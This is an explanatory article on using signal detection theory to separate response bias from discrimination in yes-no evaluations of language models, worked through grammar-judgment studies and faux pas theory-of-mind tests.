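# Separating response bias from real discrimination in yes-no tests of language models' values

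## How signal detection theory reads a yes-no answer

Researchers often use yes-no questions to test a language model's views about right and wrong, or how well it follows unwritten social rules. They describe an act and ask whether it is wrong, or tell a short story and ask whether anyone in it said something tactless. They then score the replies against an answer key, which sets the answer that counts as right for each item. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items on which the model and the key agree.

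A model's accuracy on a yes-no test depends on both discrimination and response bias. Discrimination is the ability to answer differently to items that differ in the property the question is about. Response bias is a tendency to give one answer more readily than the other, whatever the item. A biased model leans toward a default answer when the item gives it little reason to choose, so its accuracy depends a good deal on how often the test's designers happened to make that answer the right one.

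Signal detection theory, which statisticians and perception researchers developed in the early 1950s, measures discrimination and response bias separately. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, recall a radiologist's complaint from 1949 that his colleagues sorted the same X-rays differently. It later emerged that some radiologists needed less evidence than others before they reported disease. David Green and John Swets set out the theory for psychologists in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. The standard handbook, which papers on language models now cite, is Macmillan and Creelman's *Detection theory* (2005). Most of the formulas below follow Stanislaw and Todorov's article, which is a practical guide to the calculations.

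### Two models with the same score

A yes-no test might present a model with 200 short descriptions of acts, each followed by the question "Is this wrong?" The answer key labels 100 of the acts wrong and 100 acceptable. A yes to a wrong act is a hit, and a no is a miss. A yes to an acceptable act is a false alarm, and a no is a correct rejection.

Model A answers yes, meaning the act is wrong, to 95 of the 100 acts the answer key marks wrong and to 60 of the 100 it marks acceptable. Model B answers yes to 40 of the wrong acts and to 5 of the acceptable ones. Model A therefore has 95 hits and 40 correct rejections, and model B has 40 hits and 95 correct rejections. Both get 135 of 200 right, or 67.5%, even though model A calls most of the acceptable acts wrong and model B calls most of the wrong acts acceptable.

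Two real models can have similar accuracy but lean toward opposite answers. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked at a benchmark in which a model must decide whether a request calls for an outside tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of item) of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

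The hit rate, H, is the share of items with the correct answer yes that the model answers yes. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of items with the correct answer no that the model answers yes. H and F contain all the information in a table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections except the number of items, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F. Model A has H = 0.95 and F = 0.60, and model B has H = 0.40 and F = 0.05.

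Both numbers are necessary. Suppose the test had included only wrong acts. Model A would then score 95% and model B 40%, and a reader would conclude that A knows far more about morality. But a model that says yes 95% of the time regardless of the act would also score 95%. Wixted (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Signal Detection Theory*, makes the same point with a memory test. Someone who studies 25 faces, sees only those 25 again and says "yes, I saw this one" every time may have an excellent memory or none at all. Wixted calls testing only one kind of item "a surprisingly common mistake". It also occurs in tests of language models, as in a test of social blunders whose right answer never varied.

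### Evidence and a criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that each item produces some amount of evidence for yes, which can be pictured as a position on a line. Sometimes this evidence is observable. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, a psychologist adds up a child's score on a behaviour checklist and diagnoses an attention disorder at 10 points or more. The score is the evidence, and 10 is the criterion, the minimum evidence needed for a yes. In most experiments on people, only the subject has access to the evidence, such as how familiar a face feels.

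In the moral test, the evidence is how strongly an act's description pushes the model towards "wrong". If the model can discriminate at all, acts labelled "wrong" push harder on average, but the strength varies from act to act. A theft described in mild language may produce less evidence than an acceptable act that involves a knife, such as surgery. The wrong acts therefore form one bell curve along the line, and the acceptable acts form another that overlaps it.

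A model that uses a criterion answers yes to every item whose evidence lies above it. The hit rate is the share of the area under the wrong-act curve that lies above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for the acceptable-act curve. Lowering the criterion turns some misses into hits, but it also turns some correct rejections into false alarms. As long as the curves overlap, no criterion eliminates both kinds of error. The hit rate can rise while the false-alarm rate falls only if the curves move farther apart.

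Signal detection theory can be used to measure language models without assuming that anything inside the network resembles a perceiver weighing impressions. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, calls the mapping "functional, not literal" and points to medical diagnosis and eyewitness identification, where people have long used the theory in this way.

The formulas need one more piece. In the simplest version of the theory both curves are normal distributions with the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of length. Discrimination, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the two means in that unit. The criterion, c, is its distance from the midpoint between them. Put the midpoint at zero, so that the wrong acts centre on d′/2 and the acceptable acts on −d′/2. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with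 Large Language Models*, write the model in this forward form, from the hidden quantities to the answers:

P(yes, given a wrong act) = Φ(d′/2 − c)

P(yes, given an acceptable act) = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ is the function that turns a standard normal score into a proportion, so that Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1.645) = 0.95. Its inverse, z, turns a proportion back into a score. Replace the two probabilities with the rates H and F, apply z to both lines, and subtract or add:

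d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For model A, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.60) is 0.253, which gives d′ = 1.39 and c = −0.95. For model B, z(0.40) is −0.253 and z(0.05) is −1.645, which gives d′ = 1.39 again and c = +0.95. The two models separate wrong from acceptable acts equally well, and their criteria sit at equal distances on opposite sides of the midpoint. A negative c means a lean towards yes and a positive c a lean towards no. (Some authors leave out the minus sign in front of the formula, which reverses the meaning, so it is worth checking before comparing two papers.)

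| | H | F | Accuracy, all 200 acts | Accuracy, wrong acts only | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 67.5% | 95% | 1.39 | −0.95 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 67.5% | 40% | 1.39 | +0.95 |
| Yes to 95% of everything | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% | 95% | 0 | −1.64 |
| Same d′ as A and B, criterion at the midpoint | 0.76 | 0.24 | 75.7% | 76% | 1.39 | 0 |

The last row shows why ranking models by accuracy can mislead. A model with the same discrimination as A and B, but no lean toward yes or no, would get 75.7% on the balanced test, so about eight points of accuracy depend on where the criterion sits rather than on what the models can tell apart. Wixted gives a starker example, in which one person has H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 and another has H = 0.98 and F = 0.50. The first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet d′ is about 2 for both. Balancing the test removes the crudest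 error, in which saying yes to everything earns full marks, but response bias still affects accuracy. Subtracting F from H, a popular correction, does not help, because on a balanced test H − F is only accuracy on another scale.

Which answer counts as yes is a convention. If the question were "Is this acceptable?" instead and the model's judgments stayed the same, d′ would not change and c would only switch sign. The answer key matters much more, because d′ measures how well the model's answers separate the items that the key marks yes from those it marks no. A model with a consistent moral outlook that differs from the key will therefore show a low d′, just as a model with no outlook would. The value of c shows the model's lean toward one answer but not whether that lean is appropriate. The right criterion depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which becomes a practical question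 when a model has to decide whether to refuse a request.

### Working back from a published accuracy

Many papers print an accuracy and, somewhere else, the share of items to which a model said yes, without ever giving H and F. On a balanced test this is enough. Accuracy is then 0.5 + (H − F)/2, the form in which the University of Birmingham gives it for yes-no procedures, and the yes-rate is (H + F)/2. Adding the two, or subtracting one from the other, yields

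H = accuracy + yes-rate − 0.5

F = yes-rate − accuracy + 0.5

Model A says yes to 155 of the 200 acts, a yes-rate of 0.775. So H = 0.675 + 0.775 − 0.5 = 0.95, and F = 0.775 − 0.675 + 0.5 = 0.60, as before. If yes is the right answer for a proportion p of the items instead of half, the same steps give H = (accuracy + yes-rate − 1 + p)/(2p) and F = (yes-rate − accuracy + 1 − p)/(2(1 − p)).

The identities hold only if every reply was counted as a yes or a no, so they can give meaningless results for a model that often dodged the question. Rounding errors in the published figures also carry through to the results. If a paper had rounded model A's figures to 68% and 78%, H would come out as 0.96 and d′ as 1.50, because z climbs steeply near 0 and 1. The number of items limits precision too. With 100 acts of each kind, the standard error of model A's d′ is about 0.25, so a gap of a few tenths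 between two models on a test of this size is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Rates of 0 and 1

Language models with a strong default often say yes to every item of one kind. The formula then fails because z(1) is infinite and z(0) is negative infinity. The usual fix, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to each of the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, so that H becomes (hits + 0.5)/(wrong acts + 1) and F becomes (false alarms + 0.5)/(acceptable acts + 1). Its advocates apply it to all the data, whether or not the rates are extreme. The correction lowers Model A's d′ from 1.39 to 1.35.

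Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the log-linear rule with a common alternative that changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate. He simulated 10,000 experiments for each combination of true d′, criterion and number of trials. The log-linear rule's estimates were usually closer to the true d′, and they were always too low. Both rules performed poorly when the criterion was extreme. With a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of 0.95 and 100 trials, the alternative rule produced an average estimate of 0.56. That combination is rare among human subjects but plausible for a chatbot that agrees with nearly everything. Chen, Daly and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'*, found in newer simulations that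 the number of trials and the difficulty of the task can also distort the estimate.

The correction cannot supply information that the test never collected. Suppose a model says yes to all 100 wrong acts and to 60 of the 100 acceptable ones. Its corrected d′ is 2.33. With 1,000 acts of each kind and the same two rates, it would be 3.04, solely because the test is longer.

A source-memory experiment in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) had a related problem. Models had to say whether they had generated a word pair themselves or the experimenters had provided it. The hit rate was at its ceiling throughout, with z(H) at about 2.75 after the log-linear correction. d′ and c give separate information only if both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate can vary. Here H was fixed, so both measures depended only on F, with c = d′/2 − 2.75. A model that rarely said "I generated this"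 about provided pairs therefore got both a high d′ and a less liberal criterion, and the paper concluded that neither measure could separate discrimination from bias in that experiment.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

If d′ stays at 1.39 while the criterion varies, the pair (F, H) changes from (0.60, 0.95) at c = −0.95 to (0.24, 0.76) at c = 0 and (0.05, 0.40) at c = +0.95. Plotted with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical, these pairs form a bowed line from the bottom left corner to the top right, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Models A and B are two points on the same curve, so their rates could have come from one model given two different instructions, one to flag anything doubtful and the other to accuse nobody without good cause.

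The area under the curve, AUC, sums up discrimination without reference to any particular criterion. With equal variances it follows directly from d′:

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

For A and B, the AUC is Φ(0.984), or about 0.84. This means that if one wrong act and one acceptable act are picked at random, the wrong act produces the stronger evidence of wrongness 84% of the time. A model with this AUC that had to choose the worse act from each pair would be right 84% of the time, provided it had no preference for the first or second position. It would not need a criterion to make that choice. An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination. A value reliably below 0.5 means that acceptable acts tend to look worse to the model than wrong ones, which response bias cannot cause.

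### Where the points come from

In research on people, experimenters get several points on one curve by asking for confidence ratings or by repeating the test under different instructions. Both methods have close counterparts in tests of language models.

Before a model prints a word, it computes a probability for every word that could come next. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used these probabilities to study how well models judge whether a German text comes from a human or an AI. For each text, he subtracted the log-probability of the answer "Mensch" (human) from that of "KI" (AI). The difference is a graded score, positive when the model prefers "KI". Moving a threshold through all the scores gives a full ROC curve from one run of the test, and the area under the curve (AUC) converts to discrimination by d′ = √2 · z(AUC). The criterion c comes from the threshold at zero,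 where the preferred answer switches. Laubrock asked every question with the two options in both orders and averaged the scores. He excluded from the statistical comparisons any condition in which the two answer words together held less than 30% of the model's probability. This method still works when a model gives the same answer to nearly every item. If a model says yes 199 times out of 200, its answers alone provide almost no information, but it may still give yes a higher probability for the wrong acts than for the acceptable ones.

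The other method is to change the instructions and run the test again. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight families of system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Each family had versions at three levels of clarity. They counted refusal as the yes answer, so refusing an unsafe request was a hit and refusing a safe one was a false alarm. Each family gives one observed point per model. They calculated the smooth curves through these points from each model's average d′, using the equal-variance formula, and they note that the curves "are not empirical threshold sweeps".

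These methods measure somewhat different things. Cacioli separates curves built from confidence, which includes probabilities, from curves built by moving the criterion. A curve from probabilities shows how well the preference between two words orders the items, and so how well a model could do with a better threshold. It doesn't show whether any instruction would move the model to that threshold. Repeated tests show behaviour that a user can obtain, and they remain possible where a company does not release its model's probabilities. So does asking the model to rate its own confidence, as Laubrock did in pilot work with four commercial models. But in repeated tests, an instruction may alter the evidence along with the criterion, for instance by drawing attention to a victim the model would otherwise have overlooked. The points would then lie on different curves, and fitting a single curve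 through them would be meaningless.

### If the variances are unequal

Everything above assumes that wrong and acceptable acts spread equally widely along the line of evidence. But a set of wrong acts may range from fibs to murder while the acceptable ones are all fairly ordinary, and then the curve for wrong acts will be wider. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption suspect for some tasks and point out that a plain yes-no test cannot check it, since one pair of rates fits the equal-variance model perfectly whether or not the variances are equal. With several pairs of rates, one can plot z(H) against z(F). Normal distributions give a straight line whose slope, s, equals the standard deviation of the acceptable acts divided by that of the wrong acts. In human recognition memory the slope is typically about 0.8, so the distribution of studied items is about 25% wider than that of new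 ones.

A slope of 0.8 would be enough to break the tie between models A and B. The measure that allows for it is d-sub-a:

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) · [z(H) − s · z(F)]

With s = 1, this is d′. With s = 0.8, it is 1.59 for model A and 1.17 for model B. The ordinary d′ of 1.39 would therefore understate discrimination for model A, which leans to yes, and overstate it for model B, which leans to no. *Don't use d′ for visual detection* likewise finds that a conservative criterion can spuriously inflate d′.

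In *Stop using d′ and start using da*, Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein examine how much harm this does in practice. They simulated pairs of experimental conditions with the same discrimination but different bias, and counted how often a significance test falsely reported a difference in discrimination. With a sound measure, this should happen about 5% of the time. The common single-point measures, including d′, exceeded that rate, and with many subjects and trials the rate rose to 100%. dₐ, which they estimate from several points on the curve, avoided this problem with a few minor exceptions. Their simulations concern human memory, but Cacioli found unequal variances in all three language models he tested. A gap of a few tenths in d′ between two models with very different criteria is therefore weak evidence that one of them discriminates better.

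## The dispute over yes answers in grammar judgments

In 2023 and 2024, two groups of researchers argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about whether language models can tell grammatical English from ungrammatical English. The models answered yes too often, and the groups disagreed about what that meant. The same argument later arose over tests of models' values.

### Eighty sentences, ten times each

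In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested OpenAI's davinci2 and davinci3, both versions of GPT-3, and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT on 80 sentences. The sentences covered eight constructions, such as adjective order and nested clauses, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. They asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times per sentence, which gave 800 answers per model. Eighty native speakers, ten for each construction, judged the same sentences ten times each by pressing one key for correct and another for incorrect.

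The models were right 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They said yes 74.7% of the time, although the correct answer was no for half the sentences. No model did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. People did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences and far better on the ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were biased towards yes and also "not sensitive to the violations" in the ungrammatical sentences.

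The bias is plain from the yes-rate, but the insensitivity needs a separate check. The test was balanced, so each model's accuracy and yes-rate are enough to recover H and F, and from them d′ and c:

| | Accuracy | Yes-rate | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy if c were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 0.690 | 0.510 | 0.47 | −0.26 | 59% |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 0.947 | 0.835 | 0.64 | −1.30 | 63% |
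| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 0.820 | 0.680 | 0.45 | −0.69 | 59% |

Only the accuracies and yes-rates are published figures. The other columns are calculations from rates pooled over all the sentences.

Davinci3 has the lowest accuracy of the models but the highest d′. It accepted 94.7% of the grammatical sentences and 83.5% of the ungrammatical ones, so "not sensitive" is too strong. Still, weak discrimination accounts for most of the models' shortfall in accuracy, because they would have scored only about 59% to 63% even with the criterion at the midpoint. A bias toward yes also can't explain the gap between models and people, because people had a similar hit rate but a much lower false-alarm rate.

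The pooled figures probably understate discrimination a little. The models were at chance even on the grammatical sentences with nested clauses, yet above chance on ungrammatical sentences in which the verb agrees with a nearby noun instead of its subject. If a model's criterion differs between constructions, averaging the rates before calculating d′ lowers the result.

The 800 answers also make the results look more precise than they are. Repeating a sentence ten times shows how consistently a model answers it, but gives little evidence of how the model would answer others. If davinci3 accepts the same misplaced adverb ten times, that is much closer to one observation than to ten. Treating all 800 answers as independent gives each d′ a standard error of about 0.1, while counting each sentence once gives 0.3 to 0.4. The correct standard error is between these, and nearer the larger figure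 for a model that rarely changes its answer. The difference between d′ values of 0.45 and 0.64 therefore does not justify ranking davinci3 above ChatGPT. Dentella and colleagues used mixed-effects models, a kind of regression suited to repeated measurements, and found that the three models' combined accuracy was above chance.

The models had an estimated 18% to 26% chance of switching answers from one repeat to the next. When the researchers kept only the more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of yes answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%, so random variation had been hiding part of the bias toward yes. Dentella and colleagues speculated that the models might default to yes when unsure, or that the bias might arise because grammatical text vastly outnumbers ungrammatical text in their training data.

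### The reply

Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests whether it knows grammar, but also whether it knows what "grammatical" means and can report its own judgment. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tried to measure how much this matters. They tested six models on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In separate tests, they asked the model about each sentence alone, asked it which of the two was better, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences without asking it a question.

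Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the best results. Every model that performed above chance also did better when it saw both sentences than when it judged each alone. Hu and Levy concluded that wrong answers don't prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge. They proposed treating a model's probabilities as its competence and its answers as its performance, a distinction linguists have long drawn for people.

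Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, applied this method to the 80 sentences. They wrote a partner for each sentence that differed only in the feature under test, then checked whether the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The models scored at or near ceiling on every construction except nested clauses, on which people had also scored below chance, at 47.1%. The size of the probability difference also predicted which sentences people accepted, with correlations of about 0.7 in magnitude for davinci2 and davinci3.

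They then repeated the yes-no test on the models with the wording that people had seen, which asked for a C if the sentence was correct and an N if it was not. The lean to yes disappeared in every model except davinci2. Davinci3 had leaned to yes more than any other model. The new wording removed that lean, but accuracy stayed near chance, so the change had moved the model's criterion without making it any better at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones. A lean found with one wording may therefore be due to the wording as much as to the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the original study had not included, scored higher than people by the original answer key, though some of the human participants had contradicted that key.

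### What a pair cancels

A model's readiness to say yes to a sentence can be written as b + e, where b is its general lean and e is the evidence from that particular sentence. Both are in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. For the two members of a pair, the difference is

(b + e₁) − (b + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

and the lean drops out, however large it is. Showing both sentences and asking which is better, in both orders, removes the lean as well.

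But an answer to a single question depends on b, so a model can rank every pair correctly and still say yes to every sentence. Suppose the log-odds of yes are 3 for a grammatical sentence and 2 for its ungrammatical partner. The model ranks the pair correctly, but it would say yes to the first with 95% probability and to the second with 88% probability.

Pairing still raises current models' scores. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, gave 348 English pairs to three recent commercial models. When the models saw both sentences, they agreed with the majority of human judges on 94% to 95% of the pairs. When they rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5, agreement fell to between 81% and 90%, though the coarse scale allows ties, which a forced choice does not.

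Removing the lean toward yes does not, however, remove every difference between a model's answers and its probabilities. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked models which of two sentences was more grammatical, in both orders, and compared the answers with the sentence probabilities. The question still produced worse results than the probabilities, especially in smaller models, which evidently found it hard to answer a question about grammar at all. Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found high accuracy with both methods across 21 open models, but a model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than one would expect from the probabilities of a near-identical model, so even good answers are not simply a report of the model's probabilities.

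### The original authors' rejoinder

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that the new test had replaced an absolute judgment with a relative one. A sentence either breaks a rule or it doesn't, and the human participants had judged sentences without comparing them in pairs. If probability carries information about grammar, they argued, some threshold should separate the good sentences from the bad. They tested this using surprisal, the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability. The best threshold they found classified 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, almost exactly the models' accuracy when asked to judge the sentences.

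They also complained that fewer than half of the sentences in the new test came from the original study. They objected that the claim that models were human-like rested on comparing people's judgments with models' probabilities, although Hu and Levy had themselves warned that judgments and probabilities are different things in a model. They also called the scoring of the C-or-N answers generous, because it had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct C. This last criticism is fair, but the rejoinder gives only one example and no count, so it is hard to know how much it matters.

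The threshold result looks as if it contradicts the near-perfect scores on pairs. In fact both can come from the same probabilities. An accuracy of 60% at the best threshold corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5. If the two sentences in each pair had nothing to do with each other, a d′ of 0.5 would give about 64% correct on pairs. But partners share nearly all their words, so their probabilities rise and fall together. If ρ is the correlation between the partners' log-probabilities, and the distributions are normal with equal variances, then

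accuracy on pairs = Φ(d′ / √(2(1 − ρ)))

With ρ = 0.95, this gives about 95%. Here, pairing mostly removed the variation between sentences. A bias toward yes played no part, because nobody had asked the models anything and the threshold was already the best available.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) gave a fuller version of this answer in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* In their account, the probability of a grammatical sentence is roughly P(m), the probability that someone would want to express its message m, and the probability of its ungrammatical partner is roughly P(m) multiplied by a small factor for the error. Dividing one by the other cancels P(m) and leaves only the effect of the error. When the sentences aren't matched in message, differences in P(m) can outweigh that effect. GPT-2, an early model, assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The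 moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

They tested the account on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese and found the strong correlation it predicts between the sentences in each pair. On the English data, the models ranked about 80% of pairs correctly, but the AUC for separating unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences never exceeded 0.75, even after several corrections for length and word frequency. A single sentence's probability is therefore a poor guide to its grammaticality, as the rejoinder claimed, but this does not mean that the models had failed to learn the grammar.

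The remaining disagreement is about what makes a comparison with people fair. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues hold that a test should suit the test-taker, since a task that is needlessly hard for one side exaggerates the difference. Dentella and colleagues had anticipated this argument in 2023. They wrote that if any test that works for people can be dismissed as unsuitable for models, the claim that models have human-like language can never be shown false. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, mostly sides with Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, because relative probabilities reveal sensitivity to particular rules even if grammaticality itself is all or nothing. That seems right about what the models had learned. But anyone who wants to know whether a model will judge a sentence correctly has to ask it, and the 2023 results for davinci2 and davinci3 on such questions held when the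 wording changed.

### From sentences to moral statements

A moral minimal pair might be "Ana borrowed her neighbour's bicycle after asking" and "Ana borrowed her neighbour's bicycle without asking". A researcher can ask the model "Is this wrong?" about each sentence and subtract one log-odds of yes from the other, or show it both sentences, in both orders, and ask which is worse. With either method, a general tendency to call things wrong cancels out, as the bias toward yes did in grammar judgments.

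Comparing the probabilities of the two descriptions would not work, because the probability of a description of theft or betrayal mostly reflects how often people write about such things. Grammatical errors do make a sentence less probable, since most writers follow the rules most of the time, but even in grammar the method depends on closely matched sentences. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, took sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending. In all eight models they tested, nonsensical endings like "cold laptops" raised surprisal more than ungrammatical ones like "water cold". Merely odd endings like "cold tears" raised it about as much as the ungrammatical ones in seven models, and more in the eighth. Identifying what a model is reacting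 to when probabilities differ therefore depends on how the pair was designed.

The same caution applies to moral pairs. A model that has learned to treat "without" as a sign of wrongdoing would get the bicycle pair right because of the wording alone. The test therefore also needs pairs in which the wording changes in the same way but the morality doesn't. For example, if no one expected the bicycle to be cleaned, returning it "after cleaning it" and returning it "without cleaning it" are both acceptable.

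The objection about relative judgments applies more strongly to moral judgments than to grammar judgments. Each grammar pair is built from one correct sentence and one incorrect one. Two acts can differ in how bad they are even when both are wrong or both are acceptable. If a model ranks lying under oath as worse than lying to a friend, this shows that it can order the two acts, but not that it considers either wrong. To find out where the model separates wrong acts from acceptable ones, a researcher has to ask about single acts of both kinds and report H and F.

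Pairs also need accurate labels, which are slow to check with human judges. Tang and Qu tested using language models to check them instead. Among grammar pairs whose labels people supported, ten open models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those that the main model-based filter rejected than on those it accepted. Deleting every pair the filter rejected raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of pairs at random did not change them. If the same holds for moral pairs, screening them with a model would remove many of the cases on which models and people disagree, which a test of values most needs to keep.

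## Recognizing a social blunder: a test where the right answer was always "no"

Half the sentences in the grammar test were ungrammatical, so a bias towards yes lowered the models' scores. But when every question has the same right answer, a bias towards that answer can produce a perfect score. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) found such a case among the models of 2023. Theory of mind is the ability to track what other people know, believe and feel.

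Strachan and colleagues used short stories about a faux pas, a remark that hurts someone because the speaker doesn't know or has forgotten some fact. In one story, Jill moves house and puts up new curtains. Her best friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. Four questions follow, about whether somebody said something they should not have said, what it was, a detail of the story, and whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. Strachan and colleagues scored only the last question, for which the right answer was no in every story, and they gave a point only to replies that committed to no.

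GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open model LLaMA2-70B each took the test 15 times, and 51 people also took it. The test used ten published stories and five new ones. LLaMA2-70B scored 100% in all but one run and beat the people. GPT-4 scored well below them, and GPT-3.5 scored close to zero. This ranking was odd because LLaMA2-70B was the weakest of the three models on the other tests, while GPT-4 matched or beat people on all of them, including irony and hints.

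Nearly all the errors by the two GPT models were replies that the story did not contain enough information to tell whether the speaker had known. Only 2 of 349 responses stated that the speaker had known.

### Three explanations for the low score

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The first, "failure of inference", was that GPT-4 could not work out what the speaker knew. The second, "Buridan's ass", named after the donkey that starves between two equal bales of hay, was that GPT-4 could produce the right interpretation but did not rate it above the alternatives. The third, "hyperconservatism", was that GPT-4 rated the right interpretation as the most likely but still gave no definite answer, perhaps because OpenAI had trained its models not to make unsupported claims.

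To decide between these explanations, the researchers instead asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know. A model that could not make the inference should still fail, one that treated the alternatives as equally good should list several, and one that was merely cautious should now answer correctly. GPT-4 answered correctly every time. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, though it needed a further prompt on about 3% of items and missed the faux pas on about 9%.

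The new wording moved GPT-4's criterion by reducing the evidence it needed before it answered "didn't know". It could not show whether GPT-4 discriminated between speakers who knew and speakers who didn't, because the stories contained no speakers who knew. The explanations that came with the answers do not help much. The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* sorts them by type, and the most common elaboration was circular. One reply said that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new because she had commented without realizing that Jill had just bought them.

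### Stories in which the speaker knew

Strachan and colleagues saw that a model biased towards attributing ignorance would get full marks on either wording without using the story, so they wrote six new stories, each in three versions. In one story, Michael meets Amanda, a former classmate, at a reunion. At school he was an awkward boy who wrote poetry. In the faux pas version, Amanda tells him she hopes an awkward boy who wrote poetry won't turn up. In the neutral version, she asks where the bar is. In the knowledge-implied version, she asks, "Do you still write poetry?" The key question is whether it is more likely that Amanda knew or didn't know that Michael was that boy.

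Each of 900 people answered about one version of one story. Each model answered every version of every story 15 times, which gave 90 answers per model for each type of version. People and both GPT models chose "didn't know" more often for the faux pas versions than for the neutral ones, and "knew" more often for the knowledge-implied versions than for the neutral ones. LLaMA2-70B also distinguished faux pas from neutral versions, but it did not reliably distinguish neutral from knowledge-implied versions.

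So a default answer of "didn't know" had probably inflated LLaMA2-70B's score on the original test, while a default of "it is unclear" had hidden much of GPT-4's ability. The evidence that LLaMA2-70B failed to make the distinction is weak, though. The Bayes factor was 0.56, so the data were less than twice as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. LLaMA2-70B's answers to the faux pas stories also show some discrimination, but the original test could not measure how much.

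One-sided scoring of faux pas tests is older than language models. The adult version has ten control stories without a faux pas, but clinical researchers do not always score them. *Normal Performance in Non-Visual Social Cognition Tasks in Women with Turner Syndrome*, for example, used them only as distracters and gave no points for them.

Thiébaut, White and colleagues (2015), in *Does Faux Pas Detection in Adult Autism Reflect Differences in Social Cognition*, asked 35 autistic adults and 43 other adults whether cartoons depicted something embarrassing. On cartoons with a faux pas, the autistic adults were right 74% of the time and the others 79%, which was not a statistically significant difference. On cartoons without one, the figures were 75% and 90%. Mean d′ was 1.4 for the autistic group and 2.0 for the others, and 57% of the autistic group leaned towards yes, compared with 21% of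 the others. Scoring only the faux pas cartoons would have shown no clear difference in discrimination or bias.

### A hit rate of 100%

The six new stories also make it possible to calculate d′ and c for the models. The question to use is whether somebody said something they should not have said, because Strachan and colleagues report the share of yes answers to it for each version. The correct answer is yes for the faux pas versions and no for the neutral ones.

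| | Yes, faux pas (H) | Yes, neutral (F) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.6% | 19.3% | 82% | 1.85 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15.5% | 92% | 3.54 | −0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71.1% | 64% | 1.99 | −1.55 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 | −2.54 |

Only the yes-rates are published figures. The models' d′ and c include the log-linear correction.

LLaMA2-70B answered yes every time, even when the remark was a question about where the bar was. Its d′ of 0 is also a product of the correction, because discrimination can't be measured when the hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%. GPT-3.5 objected to 71% of the neutral remarks, yet its d′ is slightly higher than people's, entirely because of how the correction treats the hit rate. Any model with 90 hits out of 90 gets a z(H) of 2.54, whether its true hit rate is 97% or 99.99%.

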